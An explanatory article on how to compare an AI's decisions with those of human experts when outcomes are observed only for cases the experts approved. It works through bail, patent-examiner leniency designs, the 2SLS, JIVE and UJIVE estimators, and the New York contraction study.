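# Testing whether an AI decides better than human experts when cases are assigned to experts quasi-randomly

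## Why can past decisions not simply be used to score an AI?

Judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, doctors decide whether patients need a test, and loan officers decide whether applicants get credit. Each has to judge how a case will turn out. An AI trained on records of these decisions can make them too, and economists, statisticians and computer scientists have spent about a decade trying to establish whether it would make them better. The main obstacle is that the expert's decision determines which outcomes we can observe. One family of methods partly gets around this by using the fact that courts and hospitals often assign cases by rota or shift. Strict and lenient experts then receive much the same mix of cases, so the lenient experts' cases provide some information about the cases that strict experts refuse.

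### The bail decision

Pre-trial release in the United States is the standard example. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set a sum of money as bail, or order detention. The judge must predict whether the defendant, if released, would miss court or commit a new crime, and does not rule on guilt or punishment. In New York, the judge considers only the risk of missing court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and treated the decision as a single choice of whether to release the defendant. Judges released 73.6% of defendants. Of those released, 15.2% failed to appear in court and 25.8% were arrested again before their case ended.

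D is the judge's decision, with D = 1 for release and D = 0 for detention. Y\* is what the defendant would do if released, with Y\* = 1 for misconduct and Y\* = 0 for none. Every defendant has a Y\*, including those who stay in jail, for whom it is hypothetical. X stands for the recorded features, such as the charge, the criminal record and age. V stands for private information that the judge sees and the AI does not, such as the defendant's demeanour or a remark by the defence lawyer. The AI uses only X, but Y\* may depend on both X and V.

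The court's files contain Y\* only where D = 1. Where D = 0, the entry is blank and should not be read as a zero, because a defendant who missed no hearings while in jail might well have missed one if released. The New York researchers named this the problem of selective labels in a companion paper, *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A "label" in machine learning is a recorded outcome. The problem occurs wherever a decision determines whether its own outcome is observed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from diagnostic testing, hiring, credit, child welfare, financial auditing and social media moderation.

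### Who competes, and at what

"Better than the experts" can mean several things. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) separates three ways of deciding: the judge decides without a recommendation (human-alone), the judge decides after seeing the AI's recommendation (human-with-AI), or the AI's recommendation is the decision (AI-alone). Even if AI-alone does better than human-alone, seeing the AI's recommendations may not improve judges' decisions, because judges may disregard them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes and largely ignored it.

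The human decisions in the comparison often come from experts who already use a decision aid. New York's judges received a release recommendation from a six-item checklist, so, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, they were comparing their algorithm with judges who had the checklist's help.

Past cases also provide different evidence about each of the three arrangements. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that a researcher can run an AI on any past case and see what it would have decided. A researcher cannot do the same with a judge, so if the judge saw a recommendation, there is no record of what that judge would have decided without it. However, only the judge's decisions took effect and produced outcomes. Studies of past decisions therefore mostly compare the AI alone with whichever human arrangement produced the records.

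A better prediction also doesn't always lead to a better decision. A prediction is a number, such as a 12% chance that a defendant will miss court. To turn it into a decision, someone has to set the highest risk worth accepting to keep a person out of jail. A more accurate prediction changes the decision only if it moves the estimated risk across that threshold. If an AI corrects a defendant's estimated risk from 8% to 4%, and any sensible judge would release the defendant at either figure, the decision stays the same.

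Bail is a favourable setting because jail prevents flight, so the effect of detention is known and only the risk is uncertain. A school that can predict which pupils are likely to drop out still has to find a way to keep them enrolled. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout early-warning system, which suggested that the system had little or no effect on students' success. Even in bail, judges may have goals that the measured outcome does not capture.

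A single outcome also cannot show whether a decision was good. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study of how to assess decision-makers, stresses that outcomes depend partly on chance. A judge who releases someone with a 3% risk has not necessarily made a mistake if the bad outcome occurs, so comparisons have to use rates over many cases.

### A thousand defendants

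Suppose that judges hear 1,000 defendants and release 800, of whom 120 (15%) go on to offend, meaning any misconduct. An AI reads the same files and would also release 800 defendants, 700 of whom the judges also released. Of those 700, 84 offended.

| | AI would release | AI would detain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges released | 700, of whom 84 offended | 100, of whom 36 offended |
| Judges detained | 100, outcomes unknown | 100, outcomes unknown |

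The top right cell favors the AI. It would have detained 100 people whom the judges released, and 36 of them offended, three times the rate among the 700 whom both would release. But to keep releases at 800, the AI would also have to release 100 people whom the judges jailed. The files contain no outcome for these people, so nobody knows how many would have offended. The AI's total would be 84 if none of them offended and 184 if all of them did. The judges' total was 120, so the AI beats them only if fewer than 36 of those 100 would have offended.

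The width of the range, 100 cases in 1,000, equals the share of defendants whom the judges refused and the AI would accept. D'Amour derives the same result in general form. If the AI is only ever stricter than the experts, the range shrinks to a single value, because every case on which they differ has a recorded outcome.

The cells where the judges and the AI agree drop out of the comparison. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this, which is useful when needless detentions count as errors too. If a needless detention has the same weight as a released offender, the judges make between 120 and 320 errors, depending on how many of their 200 detainees would have behaved, and the AI makes between 148 and 348. Subtracting one range from the other gives the AI anywhere from 172 fewer errors than the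 judges to 228 more. But the 100 people whom both would detain add the same unknown number of errors to each side, so comparing case by case cancels that number and narrows the range to between 72 fewer and 128 more. The break-even point is still 36. It would change with the weight on needless detention if the AI released more or fewer people than the judges did.

### Accuracy on the released

The usual way to test a predictive model is to set aside some cases with known outcomes and count its errors on them. Here the only cases with known outcomes are the 800 defendants whom a judge chose to release. The AI is correct for 652 of them, or 81.5%: it would release 616 who stayed out of trouble and detain 36 who did not. Its accuracy over all 1,000 defendants could be anywhere from 65.2% to 85.2%, because it could be wrong about all 200 of the defendants the judges detained, or right about all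 of them.

More data of the same kind would not help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) explains that as the sample grows, the measured error converges to the error rate among released defendants, P(error | D = 1), which generally differs from the rate among all defendants. Scoring on released defendants can also make a useless rule look good. "Release everybody" scores 85% on the 800, higher than the AI, because the judges have already detained the people they thought riskiest. Training a model on such cases leads to the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) observes that the model estimates the risk of a person whom a human has already judged fit for release, rather than the risk of any person who comes before the court.

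Lenders can measure the size of the error by accepting some applicants without screening them and waiting to see who defaults, which a court can hardly do. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from the German lender Kreditech, which gave loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them first. Their default rate was 1.7 times that of customers accepted in the normal way.

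*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of randomly approved loans to measure the error that arises when a lender tests a model only on applicants it had accepted. The model's true AUC, the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, was about 0.80 (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). Estimates from accepted applicants were off by about 0.12. Estimates of the share of bad loans among those the model would approve were off by 3.6 percentage points. In a simulation, the estimated share was 1.4% and the actual share was 21%, but the simulated applicants were mostly bad risks, so the real-data figures are the better guide.

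Errors of this kind have legal consequences because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that an assessment based only on observed outcomes may misjudge whether a system meets this requirement.

### Agreement with the experts

An AI's rate of agreement with the experts does not show whether its decisions lead to better outcomes, although it can be calculated for every case because the experts' decisions, unlike outcomes, are always available. In the example, the AI and the judges agree about 800 of 1,000 defendants, releasing 700 and detaining 100. The agreement rate is 80% whether the AI's releases lead to 84 offences or 184.

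If an AI is scored by how often it matches the expert's past decisions, every disagreement counts as the AI's mistake. A perfect copy of the expert would get the highest score despite being no better than the expert, and an AI that was better would lose marks for each case it improved. Copying experts also differs from forecasting outcomes in practice. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) includes a model trained to reproduce past screening decisions. It predicted the later outcome significantly worse than models trained on that outcome, even though it had access to variables that those models lacked.

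Scoring an AI by its agreement with experts also requires choosing which experts. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* describes a study of insurance claims that had no answer key. To make one, the researchers would have had to ask specialists, and the key would then have depended on which specialists they happened to consult.

### Filling in the blanks

That leaves estimation. For each jailed defendant, find released defendants with the same X, and assume that the jailed one would have offended at their rate. Kleinberg and colleagues do this as a first step, and say themselves that it rests on a strong assumption. In symbols, the assumption is

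P(Y\* = 1 | X, D = 0) = P(Y\* = 1 | X, D = 1).

This assumption holds if judges look only at X, or if whatever else influences them is unrelated to Y\*. It fails when judges use private information well, and relying on it can then reverse the conclusion about who decides better. Suppose the 100 people whom the judges jailed and the AI would release look identical on paper to another 100 whom the judges released. The judges can also see whether a defendant has a relative in court to vouch for them, which the files don't record. Suppose defendants with a relative present offend 10% of the time and those without offend 50% of the time, and the judges release the first group and jail the second. The files show 10 offences among the 100 people released. Applying that rate to the 100 people jailed gives the AI 84 + 10 = 94 offenders, fewer than the judges' 120. The true figure is 84 + 50 = 134,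 more than the judges'. The recorded data can't reveal the error, because the relative's presence is part of V.

But V also includes factors that may have nothing to do with risk, such as the judge's mood and the defendant's clothes. If those factors drive the decisions, jailed defendants are no riskier than released ones with the same record, and the estimate is about right. The method is therefore reliable to the extent that judges' private information doesn't help them predict risk, but how much it helps is a large part of what the comparison was meant to find out.

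Some jailed defendants also have no released counterpart. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where an arrest for murder can make a person ineligible for release. Standard corrections give extra weight to the released defendants who most resemble the jailed ones, which requires every type of defendant to have had some chance of release. In the lending data, Kozodoi and colleagues found that this kind of reweighting slightly increased the error in the AUC, from 0.123 to 0.128. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest accepting the experts' view wherever they consistently refuse. This is reasonable for training a useful model, but a comparison between the model and the experts would then assume that the experts were right in those cases.

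The comparison lacks a released defendant who resembles the jailed one in both X and V. Another judge's cases may include one, because one judge might release a defendant whom another would jail. Leniency designs start from this possibility.

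## How does random assignment to strict and lenient experts help?

Patents make a simpler first example than bail because the outcome is visible whether or not an application is granted, since a firm that loses one application can still file others. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a patent adds to the number of applications a firm files later. The US patent office flips a coin to send each startup's application to one of two examiners, one who grants 70% of applications and one who grants 50%. Over the next five years, firms that drew the lenient examiner file 3.0 further applications on average, and firms that drew the strict examiner file 2.6.

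Comparing firms that got a patent with firms that didn't would probably give too high an answer. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, a manual for studies of this kind, point out that firms with bigger research budgets or better scientists may submit stronger applications, and would file more later even without the patent. Comparing the two examiners avoids this problem, because the coin gives both of them the same mix of firms. Per thousand applications, the figures are:

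| | Lenient examiner | Strict examiner | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications granted | 700 | 500 | 200 |
| Later applications by the same firms | 3,000 | 2,600 | 400 |

If the examiners differ only in how many patents they grant, the 400 extra filings must come from the 200 extra grants, which makes two filings per grant. With D = 1 now standing for a grant and Y for the number of later applications, the calculation is

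effect = (E[Y | lenient] − E[Y | strict]) / (P(D = 1 | lenient) − P(D = 1 | strict)) = 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.

The examiner serves here as an instrument, meaning something that shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Leniency designs all use this division, and they need four assumptions:

- Random assignment: which examiner gets an application has nothing to do with the application or the firm.
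- Relevance: the examiners differ in leniency.
- Exclusion: the examiner affects the firm's later patenting only by granting or refusing the patent.
- Monotonicity: the lenient examiner grants every application that the strict one would grant.

Relevance is easy to check from the grant rates. The other three assumptions can be partly tested, but the case for them rests mainly on knowledge of how the office works.

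### The firms whose grant depends on the examiner

Under monotonicity, the figure of 2 is the average effect of a patent on the compliers, the 20% of firms that get a patent only if they draw the lenient examiner, rather than on all firms. Another 50% would get a patent from either examiner, and the other 30% would get one from neither. The coin makes no difference for these firms, so the comparison contains no information about what a patent does for them. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) proved this result in general and named the quantity the local average treatment effect. If the office used the coin flip to grant patents, instead of to assign examiners, researchers could learn the average effect for all firms.

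The proof shows why monotonicity matters. Suppose there are also defiers, whom the strict examiner would accept and the lenient one refuse. Then the difference in average outcomes between the two examiners is

(share of compliers × their average effect) − (share of defiers × their average effect).

With 30% compliers and 10% defiers, the grant rates would still be 20 points apart. If a patent added 2 filings for each complier and 6 for each defier, the difference in average filings would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the researcher would conclude that patents do nothing even though they help every firm. If the effect were the same for every firm, the formula would return that effect even with defiers.

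Researchers can't identify individual compliers, because when the lenient examiner grants a patent, the strict one might have granted it too. But they can calculate the compliers' average features by subtraction. If 90 of the lenient examiner's 700 successful firms had venture capital before they applied, and 70 of the strict examiner's 500 did, then 20 of the 200 extra grants went to firms with venture capital, or 10% of compliers. Researchers use these averages to check whether the close cases resemble the rest.

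With more than two examiners, each pair has its own compliers, and the estimate is a weighted average over pairs. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that a pair's weight is proportional to the two examiners' shares of the caseload and to the square of the difference in their leniency. If three examiners have equal caseloads and grant 50%, 60% and 70% of their cases, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, so the pair with the strictest and most lenient examiners receives two thirds of the weight and each other pair receives a sixth. Under monotonicity, no weight is negative, but the average leans towards cases on which the extreme examiners disagree, even if those cases are of no special interest.

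### Where the design came from

Criminologists in New Jersey reported in 1932 that the harshest trial judge in their data imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%, even though defendants were assigned to judges at random. The same study described an experiment in which over a hundred mathematics teachers marked the same exam and gave it scores from 28 to 92. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) begins its history of the method with these findings. Differences this large are a problem for fairness, but when cases are assigned at random, they also come close to an experiment.

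Imbens and Angrist discussed the idea in their 1994 paper, using the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. They said their theorem would probably not apply there, because officials who weigh several criteria are unlikely to satisfy monotonicity. Waldfogel nevertheless used differences between judges in 1995 to study which cases go to trial, and Kling used them in 2006 to estimate how the length of a prison term affects later earnings. Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies since, on subjects that include foster care, bankruptcy, disability benefits and medical diagnosis.

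The decision-maker can be a company rather than a judge or an official. In the World Bank's *Judge leniency IV designs*, the economist David McKenzie describes a study of hospitals by Doyle and colleagues that relies on ambulance companies. Emergency calls go to companies almost at random, and the companies favour different hospitals. Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad used judges to study whether children in Norway are more likely to claim welfare if their parents receive disability insurance. Among the judges who hear appeals from refused applicants, a strict judge (at the 10th percentile) allowed 9% of appeals and a generous one (at the 90th) allowed 22%.

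These gaps are small compared with the gap in an experiment that randomises the decision itself, so McKenzie warns that the designs need large samples; the ambulance study had over 100,000 patients. If two decision-makers differ by 10 percentage points in leniency, the researcher divides the difference in outcomes by 0.1, which also multiplies the chance error in that difference by ten. Matching the precision of a direct experiment then takes roughly a hundred times as many cases.

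### Comparing examiners within an art unit

*What is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2017), the study on which the two-examiner example is modelled, describes how the real patent office assigns applications. The office first sends each application to an art unit, a group of examiners who specialise in a narrow technology such as electrical connectors or earth boring. During the study period it had about 13,000 examiners in more than 900 units, with 13 in the median unit. Within a unit, the application with the earliest filing date goes to the first examiner who becomes free. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that many units assign applications by the last digit of the serial number. These two rules aren't a lottery, but they have nothing to do with the merits of the invention.

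Applications do differ between units, though. If one unit grants 80% of its applications and another 50%, the gap may reflect the technologies as much as the examiners, and firms in the two fields would later patent at different rates anyway. So researchers compare examiners only within the same unit and year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call unit and year necessary controls, because assignment is as good as random only within a given unit and year. Researchers therefore measure relative leniency, which is how far an examiner's grant rate lies above or below the rate for that unit in that year. They may also control for features such as the number of claims in an application, but only to reduce noise.

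Which controls a study needs depends on how cases are assigned. In Philadelphia, bail hearings go to one of six magistrates on a rotating schedule, so a defendant's magistrate depends on the chance timing of the arrest (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2023, *Canonical Research Designs VI*). But drink-driving hearings tend to fall in the evening or at the weekend, and some magistrates may work more of those shifts. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang therefore control for the time and day in their study of bail.

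### A bias from the case's own decision

The standard way to combine many examiners in one estimate is two-stage least squares (2SLS). The first stage calculates each examiner's grant rate, adjusted for the controls, and the second uses those rates as the instrument. This works well when a few examiners each handle many cases, but poorly when many examiners each handle only a few, because each case then noticeably affects its own examiner's leniency score.

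Suppose, as an extreme case, that all examiners are equally lenient and each handles ten applications. By luck, one examiner receives eight strong applications and grants eight patents, while another receives four strong ones and grants four. In the data, the first examiner looks lenient and the second looks strict. Comparing the firms assigned to each then means comparing a stronger group of applicants with a weaker one, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

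In less extreme cases part of the bias remains. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give an approximate rule for how much:

bias of 2SLS ≈ bias of the plain comparison / ((1 − R²) × E[F]).

The plain comparison uses ordinary least squares (OLS) to compare granted and refused firms, with the same controls. R² is the share of the remaining variation in decisions that the examiners explain, which is usually close to zero. F is the first-stage F statistic, which measures how much the examiners' grant rates differ compared with what chance alone would produce, and E[F] is its expected value. If examiners don't differ at all, E[F] is 1 and 2SLS has the full bias of the plain comparison. When E[F] is 10, the bias falls to about a tenth of that, which is one justification for the common advice to distrust instruments with an F below 10. The rule assumes that the unexplained part of each decision and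 outcome has the same variance across cases.

F rises with the number of cases per examiner. For example, an office might grant 65% of applications and have examiners whose true leniency has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each examiner handles 20 cases, the expected F is about 1.9 and 2SLS keeps more than half of the bias. With 200 cases each, F is about 10. Adding a thousand more examiners with 20 cases each would make the estimate more precise, but F would stay at about 1.9 and the bias would remain.

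Chyn and colleagues simulated data with a known effect, using 100 judges and 100 defendants per judge. When the judges differed little in leniency, the 2SLS confidence intervals missed the true effect far too often.

### Leaving the case out

The obvious fix is to leave each case out when measuring its examiner's leniency. This method is called the jackknife, and in 1977 Phillips and Hale proposed an estimator based on it, JIVE. Over 90% of the studies that Chyn and colleagues surveyed use some version of it. In their simulation, JIVE's confidence intervals never missed the true value more often than they should, however little the judges differed.

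But that simulation had no controls, and JIVE can fail when there are many. For example, an art unit might have two examiners who handle five applications each, with examiner A granting three and examiner B granting two. For an application that A granted, JIVE leaves out that decision and calculates A's record as two grants out of four, or 50%. The unit's rate is five out of ten, also 50%, so A's relative leniency for this application is zero. If A had refused it, A's record on the other four would still be 50%, but the unit's rate would fall to 40%, and A's relative leniency would rise to +10 points. The application's own decision still affects A's relative leniency because it is included in the unit average that JIVE subtracts. A grant now makes the examiner look stricter, so the bias usually has the opposite sign to that of 2SLS.

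This hardly matters with few controls and many examiners, but the patent data need a separate control for every unit in every year. By the formula that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues derive, JIVE's bias would be as large as that of 2SLS if there were one control for every two examiners and the expected F were 3.

Kolesár (2013), in *Estimation in an Instrumental Variables Model with Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, proposed the version that the manual recommends, the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator or UJIVE. It changes the order of the steps. UJIVE first adjusts the examiner indicators for the controls, which involves only who handled which case and no decisions at all. It then estimates the differences in leniency between examiners from all cases except the one at hand, and combines the two:

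relative leniency for case i = (adjusted examiner indicators for case i) × (leniency differences estimated without case i).

In the small art unit, A handles half of the applications, so the adjusted indicator for A's cases is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without the application in question, A grants 50% and B grants 40%, a difference of 10 points. UJIVE therefore estimates A's relative leniency as 0.5 × 10 = +5 points, whether or not A granted that application.

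A low F matters less with UJIVE, which remains approximately unbiased even when the examiners differ only slightly, provided there are enough of them. Chyn and colleagues advise against discarding studies whose F is below some threshold, because doing so can make the distortions worse. UJIVE assumes that cases are independent, so if the office hands out applications in batches, the researcher has to leave out the whole batch.

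One alternative, IJIVE, also adjusts for the controls first but doesn't leave the case out at that step. In practice it gives similar answers. Another, FEJIV, adds the requirement that the leniency measure be unrelated to the controls, which makes the estimates slightly noisier and takes much more computation. Limited information maximum likelihood was once a standard recommendation for studies with many instruments, but Kolesár showed that when effects differ between firms, its estimate can fall outside the range of all the complier effects and so may not be the effect of a patent on any firm.

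The choice of estimator can change a study's conclusion. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) reproduces estimates by Słoczyński of how pre-trial detention affects the length of the eventual sentence, using 331,971 arrests in Philadelphia. The instrument is whether the most lenient judge heard the case, and the controls cover every combination of offence type, race, gender and period. The 2SLS estimate is 130 extra days (standard error 43), which most readers would take as solid evidence of an effect. The UJIVE estimate is 56 days (standard error 99) and the FEJIV estimate is 51 days (standard error 91), and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

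### The startup patents re-analysed

Farre-Mensa and colleagues studied 34,215 first-time patent applications by US startups. An examiner at the 75th percentile of leniency was 11.8 percentage points more likely to grant a patent than one at the 25th. They estimated that a first patent raised a startup's employment growth over five years by 55 percentage points and its sales growth by 80, and led to more patents later.

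Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-analysed later patenting using 32,514 of these applications. Examiners granted 65% of them. The table gives the estimated effect of a first patent in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses. The third column uses the original study's leniency measure, which is based on each examiner's earlier approval rate.

| The firm later... | UJIVE | 2SLS, examiner indicators | 2SLS, original measure | OLS |
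| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| files another application | 17.3 (5.5) | 23.2 (1.6) | 26.5 (2.3) | 23.4 (0.6) |
| wins another patent | 25.9 (5.0) | 24.0 (1.4) | 25.0 (2.0) | 22.3 (0.5) |
| receives a citation to a later patent | 18.3 (4.9) | 17.3 (1.4) | 21.0 (2.0) | 16.4 (0.5) |

The original conclusion that a first patent leads to more patenting still holds, but the size of the effect is less certain than the original method suggested. For the effect on filing another application, 2SLS with examiner indicators gives almost the same estimate as OLS, as the theory predicts when there are many examiners. The estimate from the original measure is about 50% larger than the UJIVE estimate, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suspect that it has the same bias as JIVE.

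The standard errors differ even more than the estimates. UJIVE's are three to four times as large as those of 2SLS with examiner indicators, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues regard the apparent precision of 2SLS as false. The 95% interval from UJIVE for filing another application runs from about 6 to 28 points. This includes every other figure in that row, so the re-analysis shows that the data are much less informative than they looked, but not that the plain comparison was wrong here. Adding further controls for the firm and its application changes the UJIVE estimate to 20.3 points, with a slightly larger standard error.

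They also checked whether lenient and strict examiners received similar applications. Of eight features fixed before assignment, seven did not differ significantly, and the eighth, the share of chemical patents, differed only slightly.

The compliers were similar to the whole sample in technology, number of claims and venture funding, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take as a sign that the estimates may hold for first-time applicants generally. There is some reason to doubt this, because among firms that also applied in Europe, the European Patent Office approved 37% of the whole sample but only about 20% of the compliers. The standard error is 10 points, so the gap could be due to chance, but we would also expect a gap like this if the applications on which examiners disagree are weaker than average.

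### From close cases to an AI's score

The same subtraction can estimate some of the outcomes missing from the bail records. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each hear 1,000 defendants drawn at random from the same pool. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 77 offend, and the lenient judge releases 800, of whom 107 offend. Under monotonicity, the lenient judge releases the same kinds of people as the strict judge, plus 100 more, and those 100 account for the 30 extra offences. Their misconduct rate is 30%, against 11% for the defendants both judges would release. This 30% can't be calculated from the strict judge's records alone, because the strict judge jails such defendants. Since people in jail can't miss court or commit new crimes outside, 30% is also the effect of release on misconduct among the compliers.

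This is not enough to score an AI, which requires the outcome of every case that the AI would decide differently from the judges. An AI might release only 40 of those 100 compliers, the ones with the shortest criminal records. The 30% average is for all 100, and the 40 could be much safer, or hardly safer at all if the judges were responding to private information. With many judges, the estimate is also a weighted average that gives more weight to disagreements between the strictest and the most lenient, whereas a count of offenders has to include each defendant once. The AI would also release some people whom even the most lenient judge keeps in jail, and comparing judges provides no outcomes for them.

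## How was a bail algorithm first compared with judges?

The comparison that started this line of research was about who should be jailed next if a court wants to be stricter than its most lenient judges, which is a narrower question than whether judges or an algorithm decide better. Those lenient judges released everyone who could be jailed next, so the files show what each person went on to do. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and four co-authors, set out the method and named it contraction, because the algorithm shrinks the group of people whom lenient judges release. The five researchers tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and used it in their larger study of New York.

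### Contraction with a hundred defendants

Suppose a rota assigns cases to judges, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 offend, and strict judges release 80, of whom 14 offend. An algorithm ranks the lenient judges' 90 by predicted risk and jails the ten riskiest. If six of those ten were among the 18 who offended, 12 of the 80 still free offend, compared with 14 of the 80 released by strict judges.

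| | Released | Offended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judges | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judges | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm | 80 | 12 |

At the same release rate, the lenient judges and the algorithm together release two fewer offenders than the strict judges. Detaining ten people at random from the 90 would prevent two offences on average, since a fifth of the 90 offended. The strict judges' ten extra detentions prevent four offences and the algorithm's ten prevent six, so in this example the strict judges do better than chance but worse than the algorithm.

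None of this requires a missing outcome. Let L = 1 if a lenient judge releases the defendant, let m(X) be the risk that the algorithm predicts from the recorded features, and let k be the cutoff above which it jails people. The combined rule releases a defendant only if L = 1 and m(X) < k, so its misconduct rate is

P(Y\* = 1 | L = 1, m(X) < k).

The data include Y\* whenever L = 1, as well as the strict judges' own misconduct rate. A researcher can lower k until the release rate matches that of any stricter judge, then repeat the comparison.

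Comparable caseloads are enough to show that the combined rule does better than the strict judges. Monotonicity isn't necessary. The strict judges may release some people whom the lenient ones would jail, because the comparison uses only totals. But crediting the algorithm with the improvement also requires assuming that the lenient judges have no special skill in choosing whom to jail.

To see why, suppose all ten people the lenient judges jailed would have offended if released, and the judges knew this from something outside the files. An algorithm deciding alone might release three of those ten and jail three of the 90 people the judges released. If one of those three had offended, there would be 12 + 3 − 1 = 14 offenders, no better than under the strict judges.

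Kleinberg and colleagues put the assumption in terms of the people whom each group of judges releases. Among defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient judges and those released by strict judges should offend equally often:

P(Y\* = 1 | m(X), released by a lenient judge) = P(Y\* = 1 | m(X), released by a strict judge).

Both sides consist of recorded outcomes, so the data can test this.

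### The New York records and the algorithm

The researchers started with 1,460,462 cases. They dropped those that needed no decision about release, for instance because the police had issued a ticket with a court date or the case ended at the first hearing. That left 758,027 cases. They set aside 203,338 of these for the final version of the study. For the 2017 working paper, they trained the algorithm on 443,751 of the remaining cases and tested it on the other 110,938.

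The algorithm is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has missed a court date before, and assigns the same risk to everyone who ends up in the same group. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The algorithm learned only from released defendants to predict whether a defendant would miss court. The study often calls this outcome "crime", but in the New York results below, misconduct means missing court.

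Among released defendants, the algorithm's AUC was 0.707. That figure alone can't show whether the algorithm would improve on the judges, because that also depends on how well the judges already ranked defendants. Even a very accurate algorithm couldn't help judges whose ranking was perfect. A standard logistic regression, which adds up a fixed set of factors, also did better than the judges, though the gains from boosted trees were 25% larger. The two methods disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. Of those whom either method placed in the riskiest 1%, only 30.6% were placed there by both.

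Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. The pattern was the same among defendants released without any bail to pay, where 59.2% of the riskiest 1% missed court. So the pattern can't be explained only by judges who meant to jail defendants but set bail that the defendants could afford.

### Whom judges jail as they become stricter

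Releasing such people isn't necessarily a mistake, because a judge may know they are risky and still think jailing them would be worse. The records don't include judges' estimates of defendants' risk, so one judge's cases can't show whether that judge misjudged the risk or knowingly accepted it. Comparing judges can help answer this, because if a strict judge ranks defendants correctly by risk, the additional people that judge jails should be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

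Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only with others who heard cases in the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. Within these groups, defendants' recorded features showed no systematic relation to the judges' leniency. They kept the 577 groups with at least five judges, which covered 56.5% of the sample and averaged 909 cases and 12.9 judges each. They then sorted the judges in each group into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the others released about 76%, 73%, 69% and 61%.

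The researchers subtracted the stricter judges' release rate from the most lenient judges' rate at each level of predicted risk, to see where the extra detentions came from. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an additional 6.6% of all defendants. If these judges had followed the algorithm's ranking, all of those extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants. That band is wider than 6.6% because the most lenient judges had already jailed nearly half of the people in it. Only 33.2% of the extra detentions came from that band, and the rest were spread over people with lower predicted risk. The pattern was similar for the other three fifths.

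This evidence is about the algorithm's ranking, and the judges might have had good reasons to depart from it. Contraction tests whether their reasons were good by counting actual outcomes. The table compares the second fifth of judges, and the average of all four stricter fifths, with the most lenient judges. In the row for random choice, jailing 6.6 of every 82.9 released people at random would prevent about 8% of the misconduct, because 6.6 is about 8% of 82.9.

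| | Second fifth | Average of four stricter fifths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra defendants jailed by the judges (percentage points) | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Fall in misconduct if chosen at random | 8% | 16% |
| Fall in misconduct, judges' choices | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Fall in misconduct, algorithm's choices | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Extra jailing the algorithm needs to match the judges' fall (percentage points) | 2.8 | 6.3 |

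The judges' extra detentions prevented only slightly more misconduct than detaining people at random would have. The algorithm could have prevented as much by jailing about half as many additional people. Its advantage was smaller against the strictest fifth of judges, but it still needed only 50.3% as many extra detentions as they did to achieve the same reduction in misconduct.

### Were the lenient judges simply better?

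To test the second assumption, the researchers trained a model only on people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then used it to predict misconduct among people released by each stricter fifth. If the lenient judges were unusually good at noticing danger that the files don't record, the people they released would be safer than their files indicated, and the model would predict too little misconduct for the other judges' defendants. Predicted and actual rates were close in all four groups, at both low and high risk.

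The test is reassuring, but it could miss a difference in skill between strict and lenient judges. Strict judges release a smaller share of the people with any given record, so if they use any private information, the people they release should be safer on average. That would lower the actual rates in the test. If lenient judges were more skilled, the predicted rates would also be lower, and the two effects could cancel out.

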